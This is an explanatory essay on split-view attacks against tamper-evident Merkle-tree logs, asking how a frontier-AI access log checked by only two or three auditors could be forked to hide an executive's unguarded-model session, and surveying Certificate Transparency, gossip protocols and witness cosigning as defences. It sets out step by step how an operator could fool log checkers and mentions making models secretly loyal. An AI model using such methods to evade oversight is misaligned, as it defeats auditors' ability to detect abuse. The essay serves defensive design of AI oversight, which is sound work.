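# Split-view defenses when only a few auditors check a frontier-model access log

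## What a split view is and why an AI access log could face one

A tamper-evident log is a list of records that its operator can add to but cannot secretly change, because anyone who checks it with simple arithmetic will notice an altered or missing record. Web browsers, programming tools and messaging apps already rely on such logs. But an operator can keep two versions of the list, show them to different people, and pass every check that either group runs on its own. This is called a split view. The usual defence is to have enough independent parties look at the log that two of them will eventually compare what they saw.

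An access log records who used a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time), when and with what permissions. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) proposes that AI developers keep records of this kind and share them with several trusted outsiders. Much of the content would be secret, so the public could not check the log, and perhaps only two or three organisations could. To see how having so few checkers affects whether the log can be trusted, it helps to build a very small one and then cheat with it.

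### A log of four entries

Suppose an access log has four entries, e1 to e4. The first three record ordinary sessions by researchers. The fourth records that at 23:50 an executive opened a version of the model that had no safety guardrails.

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, its hash. If one character of the data changes, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different pieces of data with the same hash. The operator hashes the four entries into A, B, C and D, then hashes these in pairs, then hashes the pairs together:

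```
            R4
          /    \
        AB      CD
       /  \    /  \
      A    B  C    D
      |    |  |    |
      e1   e2 e3   e4
```

This structure is a Merkle tree, and R4 is its root. If H is the hash function, then AB = H(A, B), CD = H(C, D) and R4 = H(AB, CD). Before the fourth entry arrived, C was unpaired, so the root of the three-entry log was R3 = H(AB, C). The construction follows *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's specification for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Before hashing, the specification puts one byte in front of entries and a different byte in front of pairs of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

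The operator periodically signs a checkpoint, which states the log's current size and root hash. Here the operator signs (3, R3) and later (4, R4). The signature prevents the operator from later disowning the statement.

One kind of proof connects an entry to a checkpoint, and another connects two checkpoints. The first, an inclusion proof, shows that an entry is in the log that a checkpoint describes. For e4, it consists of two hashes, C and AB. The recipient hashes e4 to get D, combines C with D to get CD, combines AB with CD, and compares the result with the signed R4. In a log of a million entries, an inclusion proof takes at most 20 hashes, so people can check one entry without downloading the rest.

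A consistency proof shows that a later checkpoint only adds entries to an earlier one. The proof between (3, R3) and (4, R4) consists of C, D and AB. The recipient checks that H(AB, C) equals R3 and that H(AB, H(C, D)) equals R4. Both calculations use the same AB and C, so the first three entries must be the same in both logs. For a log of n entries, Laurie and colleagues put the upper limit on the proof's length at log₂ n, rounded up, plus one, which is 21 hashes for a million entries.

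### Forking the log at the fourth entry

Suppose the company's servers have a gate, a program that unlocks the unguarded model only when it receives an inclusion proof for the session. The executive's session therefore needs a real log entry. Suppose also that a regulator reads the log, and that the operator would prefer to hide the session from the regulator.

The operator writes a second version of the fourth entry, e4*, which records a routine safety test at the same minute. Its hash is D*, and the tree above it ends in a different root, R4*. The operator signs both checkpoints.

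| | Shown to the gate | Shown to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth entry | e4, the executive's session | e4*, a routine test |
| Checkpoint | (4, R4) | (4, R4*) |
| Inclusion proof for the fourth entry | C, AB | C, AB |
| Consistency proof from (3, R3) | C, D, AB | C, D*, AB |

Every check passes on both sides. The two inclusion proofs are identical because the trees differ only in the fourth entry and the hashes above it. The regulator can download all four entries, rebuild the tree and get the same root that the operator signed.

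The operator cannot produce a proof that the two columns are consistent, because two checkpoints of the same size are consistent only if their roots are equal, and these roots differ. When a fifth entry with hash E arrives, the root of the gate's log becomes R5 = H(R4, E). To prove to the regulator that R5 extends R4*, the operator would need a value x for which H(R4*, x) equals H(R4, E), which would mean two different inputs had the same hash. However many identical entries the operator appends to both lists, their roots will still differ.

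Laurie and colleagues write that a misbehaving log can get around the auditing mechanisms in their specification by showing inconsistent views to different clients. Users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party, and the specification does not cover remedies. In *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*, Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues study how parties might exchange checkpoints. They describe two validly signed but inconsistent checkpoints as the only perfect evidence that a log has misbehaved. In the example, the gate holds one of these checkpoints and the regulator holds the other, so neither has evidence of misbehavior unless they compare them.

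The operator can also hide entries from the regulator without forking the log, by keeping the regulator at (3, R3) while serving new entries to the gate. A consistency proof links (3, R3) to (4, R4), so comparing the two checkpoints would reveal only that the regulator was behind. To catch this, checkers need a rule about time as well as hashes, for example that a checkpoint older than a day counts as a failure.

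### Witnessing, monitoring and relying

Three different jobs surround a log, and the word "audit" easily swallows all of them.

Witnessing establishes whether a log has one history. A witness signs a checkpoint only if it extends the last one it signed, and this signature is called a cosignature. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, an open specification for the exchange between logs and witnesses, the log sends the size of the witness's last cosigned checkpoint, a consistency proof and the new checkpoint. The witness refuses if the size does not match its own record, if the proof fails, or if the new checkpoint has the same size as the old one but a different root. A regulator that had cosigned (4, R4*) would therefore refuse (4, R4). The witness must save the new checkpoint before it answers, and it must compare and save in a single step, because otherwise two simultaneous requests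 could roll its record back to the smaller log. The witness does not read the entries, so its cosignature would be correct even if the fourth entry recorded a crime.

Laurie and colleagues require a monitor to inspect every new entry in each log it watches and to confirm that the entries produce the signed root. A monitor also needs knowledge from outside the log. A website's owner knows which certificates it ordered, so it can spot one it did not order. An access log's monitor would have to know who was entitled to which permissions and for what purpose, so Forethought wants reviewers to see each user's role and duties alongside their patterns of use.

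A relying party is a person, institution or system that acts on what the log contains. The gate does so when it unlocks the model, and a court does so when it accepts an entry as evidence. A relying party typically checks one inclusion proof against one checkpoint and does not check the rest of the log.

The regulator in the example monitored perfectly, but it saw only four harmless entries because the harmful one was in a list that only the gate received. The reverse failure can be arranged just as easily. A log with excellent witnesses and no monitor has a single history, but that history may be full of abuses that nobody has read. For this reason, the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* says that a transparency system must make it impossible to separate relying parties from monitors. Its section on how monitors should obtain well-cosigned checkpoints is still marked unfinished.

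"Auditor" here means an outside organisation appointed to check a log, and it may witness, monitor or do both. Certificate Transparency documents use "auditing" more narrowly, for checks that a log's operator has kept its promises and that the log is append-only. Laurie and colleagues list a consistent view for all readers among the properties to check, but say this one is harder to check because readers need a way to share what they received from the log.

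### Catching a fork afterwards or blocking it beforehand

Gossip is one such way. Parties exchange the checkpoints they have received and look for conflicts. This can require very little data because, as Chuat and colleagues observe, each party needs to keep only its largest checkpoint. Once a consistency proof has shown that this checkpoint extends a smaller one, the larger checkpoint will expose any conflict that the smaller one would have exposed. The gate and the regulator could exchange a single checkpoint each month and still uncover a fork from the first day.

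By then, access has already been granted. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) makes two objections to defences that work only in retrospect. An attacker can use the time before detection to install software on the victim's machine that disables the detection. An attacker who controls the victim's network connection can also block the comparison permanently, unless the victim at some point connects from elsewhere.

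In their alternative, the operator collects witness cosignatures on a checkpoint before the relying party decides whether to accept it, and the relying party rejects any checkpoint that lacks them. An attacker who holds the operator's signing key must then either control the required witnesses' keys too or reveal the false statement to at least one honest witness. The relying party can check the cosignatures without contacting anybody, so this protects the victim even if the attacker controls their network.

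In the four-entry log, suppose the gate requires the regulator's cosignature. The operator must take (4, R4) to the regulator, who will then accept only entries that hash to R4, so the doctored entry e4* is useless. If the gate instead accepts a cosignature from either the regulator or an auditor, the operator can take (4, R4) to the auditor and (4, R4*) to the regulator. Both check honestly against (3, R3) and cosign, so the fork succeeds without a dishonest witness. Relying parties therefore apply a k-of-n policy, which accepts a checkpoint only with at least k cosignatures from n named witnesses. The choice of k determines how many dishonest witnesses the arrangement can tolerate.

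A discussion on the mailing list of Sigsum (2022), a project that builds a log for signed checksums, reached the same conclusion about a single cosignature. The cosignature does not establish that no split view exists, "just that none has been presented to the witness". A witness's first cosignature establishes even less, because the witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare with the new one.

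Syta and colleagues relied on a large number of witnesses for protection. Their prototype gathered cosignatures from about 8,000 witnesses in roughly two seconds, with simulated network delays between them. They questioned whether nine servers, the number that then signed the relay list of the anonymity network Tor, were enough against state-level adversaries. An access log with three checkers has only a third as many.

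### What parties can detect without a witness

Research on file storage has defined precisely how far checkers can get without a trusted witness. Mazières and Shasha (2002), in *Building secure file systems out of Byzantine storage*, concluded that no system can ensure that users of an untrusted server notice any misbehaviour immediately. They defined a weaker property, fork consistency, under which two users will never again see each other's changes if the server hides even one change by one of them from the other.

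Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004) turned the idea into a working file system in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*. They had in mind projects that store source code on other people's servers. They cited a 2003 break-in at Debian, a free operating system, whose administrators had to freeze development for several days while they assessed the damage.

In the simplest version of their protocol, the server keeps a list of every operation on every file. A user who wants to read or change something downloads the list, checks that their own last operation is in it, adds the new operation, and signs the whole history up to that point. Suppose user A changes a file and the server hides the change from user B. B reads the old file and signs a history that omits A's change. Neither history extends the other, and from then on each user will sign only extensions of their own.

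Complete histories are too large to use in practice, so the working system has each user sign a list of version numbers, one for every user. *Building Secure File Systems out of Byzantine Storage*, a set of talk slides by Mazières, Li and Shasha, gives an example with users u and v, who both start at version 1. User u changes a file and signs (u2, v1). If the server is honest, v reads the file and signs (u2, v2). If the server hides the change, v signs (u1, v2). That list has a lower number for u and a higher number for v than (u2, v1), so no single order of events can produce both. Anyone who sees both lists can detect the fork, just as the absence of a consistency proof reveals one in a Merkle tree log.

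One attack still cannot be detected. User A comes online, changes a file and leaves. The server discards the change before B arrives, and B, who doesn't know whether A was ever there, has nothing to check the server's version against. Li and colleagues argue that this kind of concealment is the only attack that fork consistency cannot detect, and that no stronger guarantee of integrity is possible without a trusted party online.

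The operator has to keep up the concealment indefinitely. A server that has forked two users can never merge them again, because each user's later signatures build on a history that the other would reject. A single comparison between the two, at any later date, exposes the fork. The same is true of a log if each checker keeps its latest checkpoint. The operator in the example therefore has to maintain both lists, always send each reader the right version, and make sure that no checkpoint from one side ever reaches the other.

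That burden depends on who might talk to whom. A hundred independent readers form 4,950 pairs, any of which could meet at a conference and compare one line of text, while three checkers form only three pairs. The operator knows the three checkers by name and probably knows when they meet. The split can stay hidden if a few conversations don't happen, or if one captured checker (one that serves the operator or its ally) keeps quiet about what it saw. Fork consistency guarantees that a comparison will reveal the split, but it doesn't ensure that anybody makes one.

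Li and colleagues proposed a partial remedy that needs very few parties. A trusted machine, which they called a "time stamp box", has permission to write one file and updates it every five seconds. Users who all see its updates know that any fork between them is at most five seconds old. The box acts as a single witness, so the scheme works only while the box is honest. Anyone who obtains its key can write the same update into both branches, hiding the fork. They suggested running several boxes to tolerate some faulty ones, but that again raises the question of how many are enough.

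### Why an access log would have few readers

An April 2025 report from Forethought, a research organisation, argues that advanced AI could allow a very small group to seize power, even in an established democracy. One of the three risk factors it identifies is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials use capabilities in cyber attack, weapons design or political strategy that nobody else has. They might also use a model without guardrails to make later models secretly loyal to themselves.

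Several of the recommendations involve logs. Developers could restrict models without guardrails to interfaces that record and monitor use. They should log internal use and review it for attempts to tamper with security or insert secret loyalties. They should disclose who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much computing power. If trusted outsiders do not get access to a powerful capability, they should at least be able to monitor its use, and the developer should save logs and transcripts and share them with several of these outsiders.

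Forethought regards insiders, above all senior executives, as the most significant threat to its security measures, and wants those measures to hold against even the most senior of them. Yet the natural operator of an access log is the developer, which those executives run. The people with the strongest reason to show a regulator a cleaner history would therefore have authority over the staff who produce it, a problem that logs of website certificates mostly lack. Forethought asks that independent auditors have deep enough access to verify that shared information is accurate, but it does not describe how recipients could establish that they all received the same log.

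An operator has a reason to create a split view, though, only if something depends on the log. If the operator can open the model without creating an entry, they can simply leave the session out, and a Merkle tree can't reveal an event that was never recorded. Certificate Transparency addresses this problem by having browsers refuse certificates that are not in a log. An access log needs a similar check, like the gate in the example, that executives cannot switch off. An operator who wants to hide a session would then have to log it, so the obvious next move would be to show auditors a different version of the log.

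Forethought would prefer to publish everything if preventing a seizure of power were the only concern, but it accepts that publication would sometimes threaten national security, help people misuse the technology or give away intellectual property. An access log could do all three. A list of users, times and permissions would show a rival which teams are working on what, and show a foreign intelligence service whose account to steal. Forethought therefore proposes publishing redacted versions and giving fuller information to a significant number of employees, officials in the executive, legislators from all major parties, government AI safety institutes and independent auditing organisations.

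That list is longer than a regulator and two auditors, but most of the people on it would be relying parties. A legislator is unlikely to run software that stores checkpoints and verifies consistency proofs, and Forethought expects auditors to do the verifying so that officials without technical training can hold developers to account. The number of organisations that check the log could easily fall to two or three, even if the proposal were adopted in full.

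Redaction makes a split view harder to notice, because readers already expect their copies to differ. The Merkle tree can solve this problem, because a reader needs only an entry's hash to compute the root. The operator can withhold e4, supply its hash D instead, and still give the public and the auditors the same root, R4. The operator would have to mix a random value into each entry before hashing it, or outsiders could guess likely entries and test them against the hash. Secrecy therefore restricts who can monitor an access log much more than who can witness one, because a witness needs only checkpoints and consistency proofs, and a checkpoint discloses just the log's size and root hash.

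## Certificate Transparency and the gossip that browsers did not adopt

Certificate Transparency logs hold website certificates, which are already public, so secrecy does not limit who can read them as it would with an access log. The system's designers expected every browser to help check the logs. Browsers never did, so the system came to depend on far fewer checkers than planned.

A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. Organisations called certificate authorities sign these statements, and any of them can issue one for any site. If an authority gives someone other than the bank a certificate for a bank's website, that person can impersonate the bank. Chuat and colleagues cite unauthorised certificates from trusted authorities in Turkey and France, and more than a thousand authority keys that Windows or Firefox accepted at the time.

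Logging lets the bank find a false certificate that it did not order, though it does not prevent one from being issued. *CTng*, a 2026 proposal by Kong, James and colleagues for repairing the system, cites a count of 380,000 to 390,000 new certificates an hour in December 2024. Few owners could read every entry themselves, so most need a monitor to search on their behalf.

### A promise in place of a proof

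In the simplest design, an authority would submit a certificate to a log, wait for the log to publish its next tree, and give the website the certificate with an inclusion proof attached. This was impractical, as Eric Rescorla, who worked on later attempts to fix the system, explains in Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023). If the log published one tree a day, a website would wait 12 hours on average for a certificate that authorities normally issue in seconds. A site whose old certificate had expired would be unusable during the wait.

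Google needed the authorities' cooperation, because Chrome could not reject unlogged certificates until nearly all sites had logged ones. It therefore replaced the proof with a promise, the signed certificate timestamp (SCT). The authority sends the log a precertificate with the information that will be in the final certificate. The log's operator immediately signs an SCT, promising to add the precertificate to the tree within a fixed period, which Chrome limits to 24 hours. The authority then delivers the certificate with the SCT inside. The website's owner does not have to do anything, and the browser only has to verify the SCT's signature.

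The change made deployment possible, and from May 2018 Chrome required new certificates to be logged. But browsers now received only a log operator's promise to add a certificate to the tree, without proof that it was there.

### What an authority and two logs could hide

Suppose a dishonest authority issues a false certificate for example.com, and a log operator signs an SCT for it but never adds it to the tree. The browser accepts the certificate, but the owner of example.com cannot find it in the log.

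The operator did not need a split view to do this. There is only one tree, every consistency proof is valid, and any number of witnesses could cosign it. In the four-entry example, this is like the gate opening the unguarded model in return for a signed promise to log the session by tomorrow. The operator needs a fork only if browsers ask for inclusion proofs, because it then has to show them a tree that contains the certificate.

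Asking for the proof later would not stop the first attack either. The browser has to accept certificates so new that the log has not yet added them, and colluding parties can put any timestamp on theirs. Rescorla concludes that such an attacker can always impersonate the site, and that the browser will at best discover the attack afterwards.

Chrome's main protection is to require more than one SCT, which is a log's promise to include a certificate. It originally required an SCT from at least one of Google's own logs. By December 2023 it accepted SCTs from any two approved logs for certificates valid for up to 180 days and required three for longer ones. The approved logs belonged to six operators: Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Sectigo, Let's Encrypt and TrustAsia. Kong and colleagues still counted six organisations in January 2025.

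This is weaker than the k-of-n policy with k equal to two that it resembles, because each operator makes a promise only about its own tree and doesn't check the other's. Kong and colleagues add that the authority chooses which logs to use. A dishonest authority can therefore succeed by corrupting any two operators.

Honest operators also break their promises. In 2023 a flipped bit in one entry forced the retirement of a DigiCert log, and an outage at Cloudflare kept thousands of certificates out of a log past the deadline. These failures make a missing certificate weaker evidence of dishonesty, since a dishonest operator could blame a fault. They also help explain why so few organisations run logs.

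### Browsers had no way to gossip

The original design addressed split views briefly: "All clients should gossip with each other, exchanging STHs at least". STH stands for signed tree head, the system's name for a checkpoint. The design left the method to a separate document. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, later worked on a complicated draft, then abandoned it. Rescorla knew of no browser that had implemented gossip.

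Gossip saw only a little experimentation outside browsers. *Aggregation-Based Gossip for Certificate Transparency* (Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues, 2018) cites a measurement that found up to 16,800 domains that might support the server's side of gossip, but "next to no deployment in the wild". At least two monitors accepted checkpoints from a volunteer project. Eight years later, Kong and colleagues still describe gossip as neither standardised nor deployed.

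One obstacle to gossip is that browsers connect to websites, not to each other, and have no obvious way to find other browsers and exchange messages with them. Messaging apps already have a way to pass messages between users, which makes gossip more natural there.

Privacy is the other large obstacle. A checkpoint helps a browser only if the browser can also verify that the certificate it received is in the tree. To get an inclusion proof, the browser has to identify the certificate to the log, which reveals the site the user is visiting. The log's operator also sees the user's network address, so it could build a browsing history. With only a handful of logs, each operator would see a large share of everyone's browsing.

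Engineers considered several ways around this:

- **Asking through the domain name system.** The server that looks up website addresses for a user already knows which sites they visit, so it could fetch proofs without learning anything new. Chrome explored the idea and seems to have dropped it.
- **Hiding the request.** A proxy could conceal who is asking, and a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval could conceal what they are asking for. Proxies cost money to run, and Rescorla knew of no log that offered private retrieval.
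- **Having the website supply the proof.** The browser then has nothing to ask the log, provided that it already holds the matching checkpoint. If the website's proof refers to the 4 pm tree and the browser has the 5 pm checkpoint, the browser needs a consistency proof, and has to contact the log after all.

The website's proof can also identify the site if it refers to a checkpoint that few other sites use. Dahlberg and colleagues write that the IETF was discussing a remedy that would limit how often logs issue checkpoints, so that no checkpoint is rare. Rescorla and a colleague, Richard Barnes, worked out a more predictable link between certificates and checkpoints. They also considered having browser vendors distribute the checkpoints, which would have removed the need for browsers to gossip. But websites still had no practical way to obtain inclusion proofs, and by then there was little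 interest in changing the system.

### Using websites and routers as go-betweens

Chuat and colleagues showed that browsers could gossip through the encrypted requests they already send to websites. A browser includes the largest checkpoint it has seen in a request, and the site's server replies with the largest it has. The server can then pass the first browser's checkpoint on to the next visitor. Nobody outside the encrypted connection can tell which browsers are taking part.

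They designed two versions of the gossip protocol. In the first, the browser and server exchange checkpoints, and both request a consistency proof from the log whenever the sizes differ. In the second, each message carries two checkpoints and the proof that connects them, so the recipient rarely has to contact the log.

The simulation covered a year of web traffic in 112 countries, with 0.1% of users (about 2.5 million) and 287 popular websites taking part. The first version added connections to the log equal to 8.58% of the browsers' encrypted connections, and the second added 0.0058%. Under the second version, about 70% of participating browsers held a checkpoint from the past day, compared with fewer than 22% of browsers that remembered which certificates they had checked but did not gossip. A browser needed only a few kilobytes of storage.

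The design depends on participants running the gossip software unmodified and on the victim eventually reaching an honest website outside the attacker's control. It does not need many websites, since about 64% of browsers still held a checkpoint from the past day when google.com was the only site that gossiped. That is encouraging for efficiency, but nearly all the comparisons would have gone through one company.

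The evidence that gossip produces has a weakness that the simulation does not remove. If two conflicting checkpoints have the same size, anybody can see that the operator cheated. If they have different sizes, the checkers must ask for a consistency proof, and a dishonest operator can ignore the request. Chuat and colleagues would therefore send out a warning and have each recipient repeat the request. Hundreds of failed requests from different places are convincing, but an outage could explain three.

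Dahlberg and colleagues moved the comparison into the network. In their design, a router or switch copies any unencrypted checkpoints that pass through it. A separate machine later uses an anonymity network such as Tor to request proof from the log that these checkpoints are consistent. The log's operator must not be able to tell which routers are copying, or an attacker could avoid them.

This design requires no cooperation between browsers. At least one honest device must be on the path between attacker and victim, so it cannot protect somebody whose whole connection the attacker controls. Dahlberg and colleagues tested it against 20 days of measurements from 4,606 probes worldwide, representing networks with 40% of IPv4 addresses. They concluded that deploying it in a few well-connected networks would protect a significant share of users. Their prototypes processed traffic at line speed.

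The routers could also copy checkpoints only if they travelled unencrypted, and the prototypes collected them from the domain name lookups that Chrome had been exploring. Chrome later gave up that plan, which left the routers with no checkpoints to copy.

### How Chrome audits a sample of certificates

Chrome does have a channel to Google, and its engineers used that instead. Google keeps track of the SCTs and certificates that it finds in the logs, and Chrome asks whether a certificate that it has just accepted is among them. For a user with the default security settings, the procedure has three steps:

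1. Chrome selects a small proportion of the user's encrypted connections.
2. It asks Google about an SCT from each one with a k-anonymous lookup, a query that fits at least k different SCTs, so that Google cannot tell which of them the browser has.
3. If Google does not know the SCT but should by then, Chrome uploads the certificate, its SCTs and the name of the website.

The settings are part of Safe Browsing, Google's service for warning users about dangerous websites. Chrome does no auditing when Safe Browsing is off. Chrome skips the lookup if the user has chosen the enhanced version, and uploads the details of every sampled connection.

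Sampling works well against an attacker who uses a false certificate widely but poorly against one who uses it rarely. If Chrome checked one connection in 10,000, for example, a false certificate used for 50,000 connections would have less than a 1% chance of escaping every check. One used for 100 connections, perhaps against a single journalist, would have a 99% chance. An attacker who controls the victim's network could also block the report to Google.

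A split view can still defeat the audit if a log shows Google a tree that contains the false certificate and shows the monitor for example.com a tree that does not. When Chrome asks Google about the SCT, Google recognises it and the audit passes. Only comparing Google's tree with the other monitor's would reveal the fork. Monitors can gossip easily because there are few of them and they have no browsing history to protect, but users and site owners have to trust Google to do it.

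Rescorla objects that the arrangement relies on Google to guarantee that certificates have been published. He originally wrote that Certificate Transparency had "more or less given up on public verifiability", meaning that outsiders could no longer check for themselves that the logs were honest. Emily Stark of Chrome replied that he had overlooked the auditing. Ryan Hurst, who had worked in Google's security teams, argued that Chrome's rules for log operators had more to do with keeping the ecosystem healthy than with having to trust the logs. He said Chrome had been able to relax its rules on which logs to use because it could verify inclusion itself.

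Rescorla revised his article to say that the system provides "fairly limited public verifiability", but he kept the objection. He thinks Hurst's argument has some force for Chrome, mainly because Google has become the guarantor.

This extra trust adds little risk for Chrome's own users, because Google already writes their browser and could attack them through a software update. The argument is weaker for everybody else. Kong and colleagues report that Safari does no auditing, so an attacker who targets only Safari users faces no check. This arrangement would also be a poor model for an access log, because the company that writes the gate's software would probably be the AI developer, which the log is supposed to hold to account.

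### Relying on a few checkers who sign

Two later designs drop browser gossip and have a limited number of named organisations sign the checkpoints instead. The designs differ in whether those organisations communicate with each other before signing.

*Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020), a paper mostly by Google engineers, uses witnesses that never communicate with one another. The log sends its new checkpoint to each witness, and a client collects the witnesses' signatures. If there are N witnesses and up to F of them are dishonest, the client needs (N + F + 1)/2 signatures, rounded up.

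If two conflicting checkpoints both had the required number of signatures, they would carry at least N + F + 1 signatures between them. Since there are only N witnesses, at least F + 1 must have signed both. At most F witnesses are dishonest, so at least one honest witness would have signed both, which honest witnesses never do. With four witnesses, one of them dishonest, a client needs three signatures.

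This safety makes the system less tolerant of outages. If the dishonest witness in that example stays silent, all three others must be online whenever a client needs an update. In general, the paper's formula requires each honest witness to be online at least (N + 3F + 1)/(2N) of the time, which is 100% in this example. Adding honest witnesses lowers the required fraction.

The other overheads were small when Meiklejohn and colleagues simulated a system like Certificate Transparency. They assumed that 12.5% of witnesses were dishonest, that the rest were online at least 99% of the time, and that every message was delayed by a tenth of a second. Enough witnesses accepted a new checkpoint in about half a second. A client then collected the signatures in about 0.2 seconds, downloading between 17 and 44 kilobytes depending on how many recent checkpoints it requested.

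In CTng, by Kong and colleagues, the checkers are monitors that communicate with each other and also read the log entries. Kong and colleagues assume that up to f of at least 2f + 1 monitors are corrupt, and they allow any number of authorities and log operators to be corrupt. A monitor that receives a new checkpoint forwards it to the others and waits long enough for any conflicting checkpoint to reach it. If none arrives and the entries match the checkpoint, the monitor signs it. A browser accepts a checkpoint signed by f + 1 monitors, because at least one of them must be honest.

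With three monitors, one of them corrupt, two signatures are enough to rule out a split view. If the monitors did not exchange messages, all three would have to sign. The lower threshold works because each monitor waits before signing, so if the operator sends different checkpoints to the two honest monitors, each receives the other's checkpoint before it signs. The guarantee fails if an attacker can delay messages between them for longer than the design assumes.

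Kong and colleagues tested their prototype on virtual machines with 32 monitors, eight logs and 400,000 new certificates an hour. The monitors took about 33 seconds to agree. When the system had to tolerate eight corrupt monitors, this rose to 67 seconds, or to 35 seconds if the logs divided the data among the monitors. A browser would download about 249 kilobytes a day, including a full list of revoked certificates.

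Certificates in CTng contain inclusion proofs, so a website must wait for the log to close its current tree. The experiments used a period of ten minutes, which is much shorter than a day but much longer than the wait for an SCT. Today's monitors also work separately, and would have to take on a new duty together.

### Cosigners in Merkle Tree Certificates

The size of signatures eventually created pressure to change the system. Quantum computers could break the signatures that certificates now use, and the replacements are much larger. One of the smaller standard options takes 2,420 bytes per signature, compared with 64 for a common current scheme. A certificate with its own signature and two SCTs would therefore carry 7,260 bytes of signatures.

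Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Merkle Tree Certificates*, propose a new format in a series of drafts for the IETF. Today an authority signs a certificate and then sends it to other organisations' logs. In the new format, the authority runs its own logs, containing only what it has issued, and the log entry comes first:

1. The authority checks the website's request and adds an entry to its log.
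2. It signs a checkpoint, which certifies every entry in the tree. It also signs smaller trees that cover the latest entries, because these need shorter inclusion proofs.
3. It sends the new state of the log to outside cosigners, which verify that the log has only grown and add their signatures.
4. It assembles a certificate from the entry's contents, an inclusion proof, its own signature and the cosignatures.

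The browser again checks proof that a certificate is in the tree, instead of relying on a promise to add it. An authority can no longer leave a certificate out of the tree and still have it accepted, so it would need a split view to hide one. The cosigners protect against that.

The March 2026 draft requires everything that a cosigner signs for one log to be mutually consistent. A cosigner that signs a subtree is responsible for every entry before the subtree's end, even if the full checkpoint is unavailable. This prevents a cosigner from approving one branch of a fork piece by piece and later denying responsibility for the rest. Benjamin and colleagues allow a cosigner to be either a witness or a mirror, which keeps a copy of the entries. The difference matters to monitors because a witness's signature does not establish that anyone outside the authority can read the log.

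This is a closer parallel to an AI access log than today's Certificate Transparency is, because the authority both makes the decisions that need checking and keeps the record of them, as an AI developer would. Each browser vendor decides which cosigners its browser trusts, so the protection depends on how many signatures the vendor requires and from whom.

An optional, smaller certificate leaves out all the signatures. The vendor checks that selected tree hashes have the necessary cosignatures, then sends those hashes to browsers in advance. The website presents only an inclusion proof leading to one of these hashes. Users rely on the vendor's check of the cosignatures, although anyone else could repeat it.

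An early experiment by Cloudflare and Chrome used only the version without signatures. According to slides on transparency.dev, third parties therefore did no witnessing or mirroring. Chrome's servers fetched the tree hashes and verified that the log was consistent, so Google was again the checker.

Clements (2026), in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, confirmed that Chrome would rely on the new format for quantum-resistant certificates, and said that organisations could apply from July to have test cosigners included in Chrome. The standard is still unfinished, and the IETF working group's page, *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)*, lists a new draft dated 1 November 2026.

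### How many independent checkers there are

In the system browsers have used since 2018, two log operators sign a promise to log a typical certificate before a browser accepts it, but neither has checked the other's log. At least four of the six operators counted in 2023 are also certificate authorities, so they have some interest in how strictly the system treats authorities.

Many more organisations read the entries. Kong and colleagues counted 13 that run monitors, but these do not actively check for split views. They see what the logs publish but not which certificates browsers accept. Somebody must see both to find a certificate that an authority and two logs have hidden.

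Google is the only organisation known from these accounts to check routinely for hidden certificates, and it checks a sample of connections from one browser. Google also operates some of the logs, so the deployed system has one independent checker for other companies' logs and none for Google's.

The system has nevertheless exposed serious incidents, some of which led browsers to stop trusting a certificate authority. Rescorla notes that many problems with authorities are simple mistakes that nobody is trying to hide. Monitors can find these mistakes because the certificates are in the logs. The successes are therefore good evidence that reading a public log works, but much weaker evidence that anyone would notice a split view.

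Certificate Transparency also has occasional checkers. Anyone who receives a suspicious certificate can save it and the signed promises inside it, then search the public logs for it without asking permission. An attacker cannot know in advance who will check, but the operator of a secret access log could.

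## Witness cosigning in Sigsum and how many dishonest witnesses it tolerates

When a log has few checkers and everyone knows who they are, a relying party can refuse to act until it has seen their signatures. Sigsum works this way. A software publisher signs the checksum of a new release and submits it to the log. A user's computer accepts the release only if it comes with an inclusion proof and a checkpoint that enough witnesses have cosigned. A poster on Sigsum by Niels Möller of Glasklar Teknik, the company behind much of the project, also lists emergency access and shell access (direct command of a server) as possible uses, which are close to the sessions an access log would record.

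### The 2015 proposal

Syta and colleagues designed CoSi to protect authorities whose signing keys are worth stealing, including certificate authorities, time servers and app stores. The authority publishes its list of witnesses along with its public key, and each client decides which cosignatures to require. The client's rule can be a minimum number, or it can give some witnesses more weight or sort them into groups.

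A witness often cannot tell whether a statement is true, but it can refuse to sign a timestamp that is hours off, a log record out of sequence, or a second program with the same version number. Syta and colleagues argue that witnesses deter attackers even if they check almost nothing, because a thief could no longer use a stolen key in secret. For slow checks, they suggest that a witness sign once to attest that it has seen the statement and again after validating it. An auditor of an access log could use the same arrangement to confirm the log's history within seconds and report on the entries later.

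Thousands of separate signatures would take up too much space, so CoSi merges them into one, typically of less than 100 bytes. Each witness has a secret number xᵢ and a public key Xᵢ = G^xᵢ. G is a fixed element of a mathematical group in which nobody knows a feasible way to get from the public key back to the secret. The witnesses sign a statement S as follows:

1. Each witness picks a random number vᵢ and sends Vᵢ = G^vᵢ.
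2. The authority multiplies these values together to get V, computes the hash c = H(V, S), and sends c to the witnesses.
3. Each witness replies with rᵢ = vᵢ − c·xᵢ. The authority adds the replies to get r, and the signature is the pair (c, r).

A client multiplies the witnesses' public keys to get X, computes G^r · X^c, and checks that hashing the result with S gives c. Multiplying powers of G adds their exponents, so the secrets cancel out and leave V. A dishonest witness could choose a public key that cancels out another witness's key, then produce signatures that seem to include that witness even though it never took part. To prevent this, every witness must prove that it knows the secret behind its key.

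Syta and colleagues tested CoSi with up to 33,000 witnesses and found that collecting individual signatures became impractical beyond about 256. Sigsum has only a handful of witnesses, so its proofs list each cosignature.

If at most f witnesses are dishonest, f + 1 cosignatures guarantee that at least one honest witness has seen the statement, but not that the log has only one history. For that stronger guarantee, Syta and colleagues require, in a footnote, at least 3f + 1 witnesses in total and at least 2f + 1 cosignatures on each statement. With just over 3,000 witnesses, 1,000 could collude without being able to fork the log.

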